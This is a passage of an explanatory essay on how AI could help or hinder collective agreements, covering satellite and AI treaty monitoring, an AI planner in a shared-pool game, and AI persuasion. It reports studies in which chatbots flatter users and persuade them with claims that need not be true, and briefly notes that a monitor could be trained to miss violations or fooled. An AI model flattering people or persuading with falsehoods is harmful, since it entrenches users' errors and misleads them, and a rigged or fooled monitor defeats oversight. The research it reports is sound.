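Monitoring can make an agreement easier to enforce. In the bay, an inspector who catches one extra trip in four needs a fine above 12 to deter the skippers. If satellites and AI catch nine in ten, a fine of 3.4 is enough. In 2024 Fernando Paolo and colleagues used machine learning to find ships in satellite radar images, and estimated that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data. Not all of these vessels were fishing illegally, but governments could now see where to look.

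An accurate monitor can still flag many innocent people. Suppose an AI examines 10,000 sites covered by a treaty, and ten of them break the rules. If it catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other sites, it reports nine real violations and about 100 false ones. Inspectors can visit 109 sites far more easily than 10,000, but a government that punished all of them without inspection would repeat the Post Office's mistake of treating a computer's output as proof.

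Rivals would also have to trust the monitor. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors handled a similar problem under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Experts from either side could check such a measurement against an objective standard.

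Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will do something harmful. They are writing about treaties to limit military AI, but a treaty that relies on AI to detect violations would face a related problem. Each government might suspect that its rival had trained the monitor to miss certain violations, or had learned how to fool it. It would be safer to use AI to choose where inspectors go, and to judge compliance by physical evidence that both sides can examine. Ostrom's villages avoided much of this problem by keeping the users in charge of monitoring.

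AI can also help decide what happens to people who don't cooperate. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), groups of four people played a game with a shared pool of money. Each round, a planner handed out money from the pool. The players kept some and returned the rest, which grew by 40%. If they returned too little, the pool ran out.

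When the planner gave everyone equal shares, only 5% of groups lasted all 40 rounds with every player still receiving money. When it paid people in proportion to what they had last returned, no group did, because anyone who returned nothing in one round received nothing afterwards. An AI planner trained on simulated players succeeded in 55% of groups. It briefly cut off people who returned too little, and was more generous when the pool was full. Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitated the AI's behaviour. The rule worked equally well, and players liked it more.

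The AI planner succeeded partly because it controlled all the money and its goal was to make the players as well off as possible over the whole game. Canada's fisheries minister had similar control over the cod quota in 1989 but had reasons to set it too high. A better rule helps an authority that wants the resource to last, but it is less useful to people who cannot make an authority adopt it.

### Flattery and persuasion

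AI can also make people more attached to a harmful course. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Brief conversations with flattering chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. People preferred the flattering chatbots and considered them unbiased.

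Flattery can also make people less willing to repair a mistake. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their own lives, those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right, less willing to make amends, and more trusting of the model. The experiments dealt with personal conflicts rather than government policy, but a minister who has staked his reputation on a failing programme may be just as glad to hear that he is right. Companies have a reason to supply flattering advice because users like it. However, not every model flatters. When o4-mini advised an executive after losses, it objected to most proposals, including proposals to stop.

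Someone with an interest in continuing a harmful course could also use AI to persuade others to stay on it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations, most of them about British policy. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's opinions by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them nearly 5 points further. Practising against the AI did not significantly improve the debaters' results.

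The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply and answered at once, while debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters they had coached. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, but the claims did not have to be true. People's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

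AI also led people to donate more. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and AI by about 21. But AI's effect on opinions faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

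The participants were volunteers in paid surveys, and their conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. An industry would find it hard to get that much attention from the public, but it could afford to keep trying. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. A household that loses $10 a year to a sugar tariff may find it worthwhile to write to its representative if an assistant can write the letter in a minute. But sugar growers can use assistants too, and a representative who receives a million letters from each side may stop reading them.

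The letters illustrate a wider problem with assistants that serve one person at a time. Shahidi and colleagues warn that people can have good reason to use AI agents and still end up with a worse result overall, for instance because of congestion. If one job-seeker's agent sends 200 tailored applications, she is more likely to find work. If everyone's agent does the same, employers receive far more applications but have no more jobs to fill, and nobody can send fewer without hurting their own chances.

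### Interests and power

All these tools change what people know or how easily they can deal with each other, but they affect interests and power less directly. Mökander argues that AI can help people coordinate but cannot supply a shared picture of the society they want to build, because their aims conflict. Newfoundland's plant workers needed wages that year, while the inshore fishers needed more cod in the years after. A better model of the fish stock would have shown how much each group stood to lose, but someone would still have had to choose between them or compensate one of them.

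Political power can also prevent a deal, because the deal may depend on a promise that nobody can enforce. In the earlier war example, if the war continues, the country loses 6 on average and its leader, who will otherwise lose office, gains 1. If he stopped in exchange for a pension and immunity from prosecution, the country would lose only 3 and he would gain 3, leaving both better off. An AI mediator could suggest this in seconds. But the leader knows that once he has resigned, the new government can cancel the pension and prosecute him. Krier acknowledges this kind of problem, citing the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it.

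Better information might still change the leader's interests indirectly. If voters trusted an independent forecast that the war was already lost, more of them might forgive him for ending it, and he would end it once doing so gave him more than a 20% chance of keeping office. But voters would have to see the forecast and keep trusting it despite his attempts to discredit it, and he could use the same persuasive AI to tell them that victory was close.
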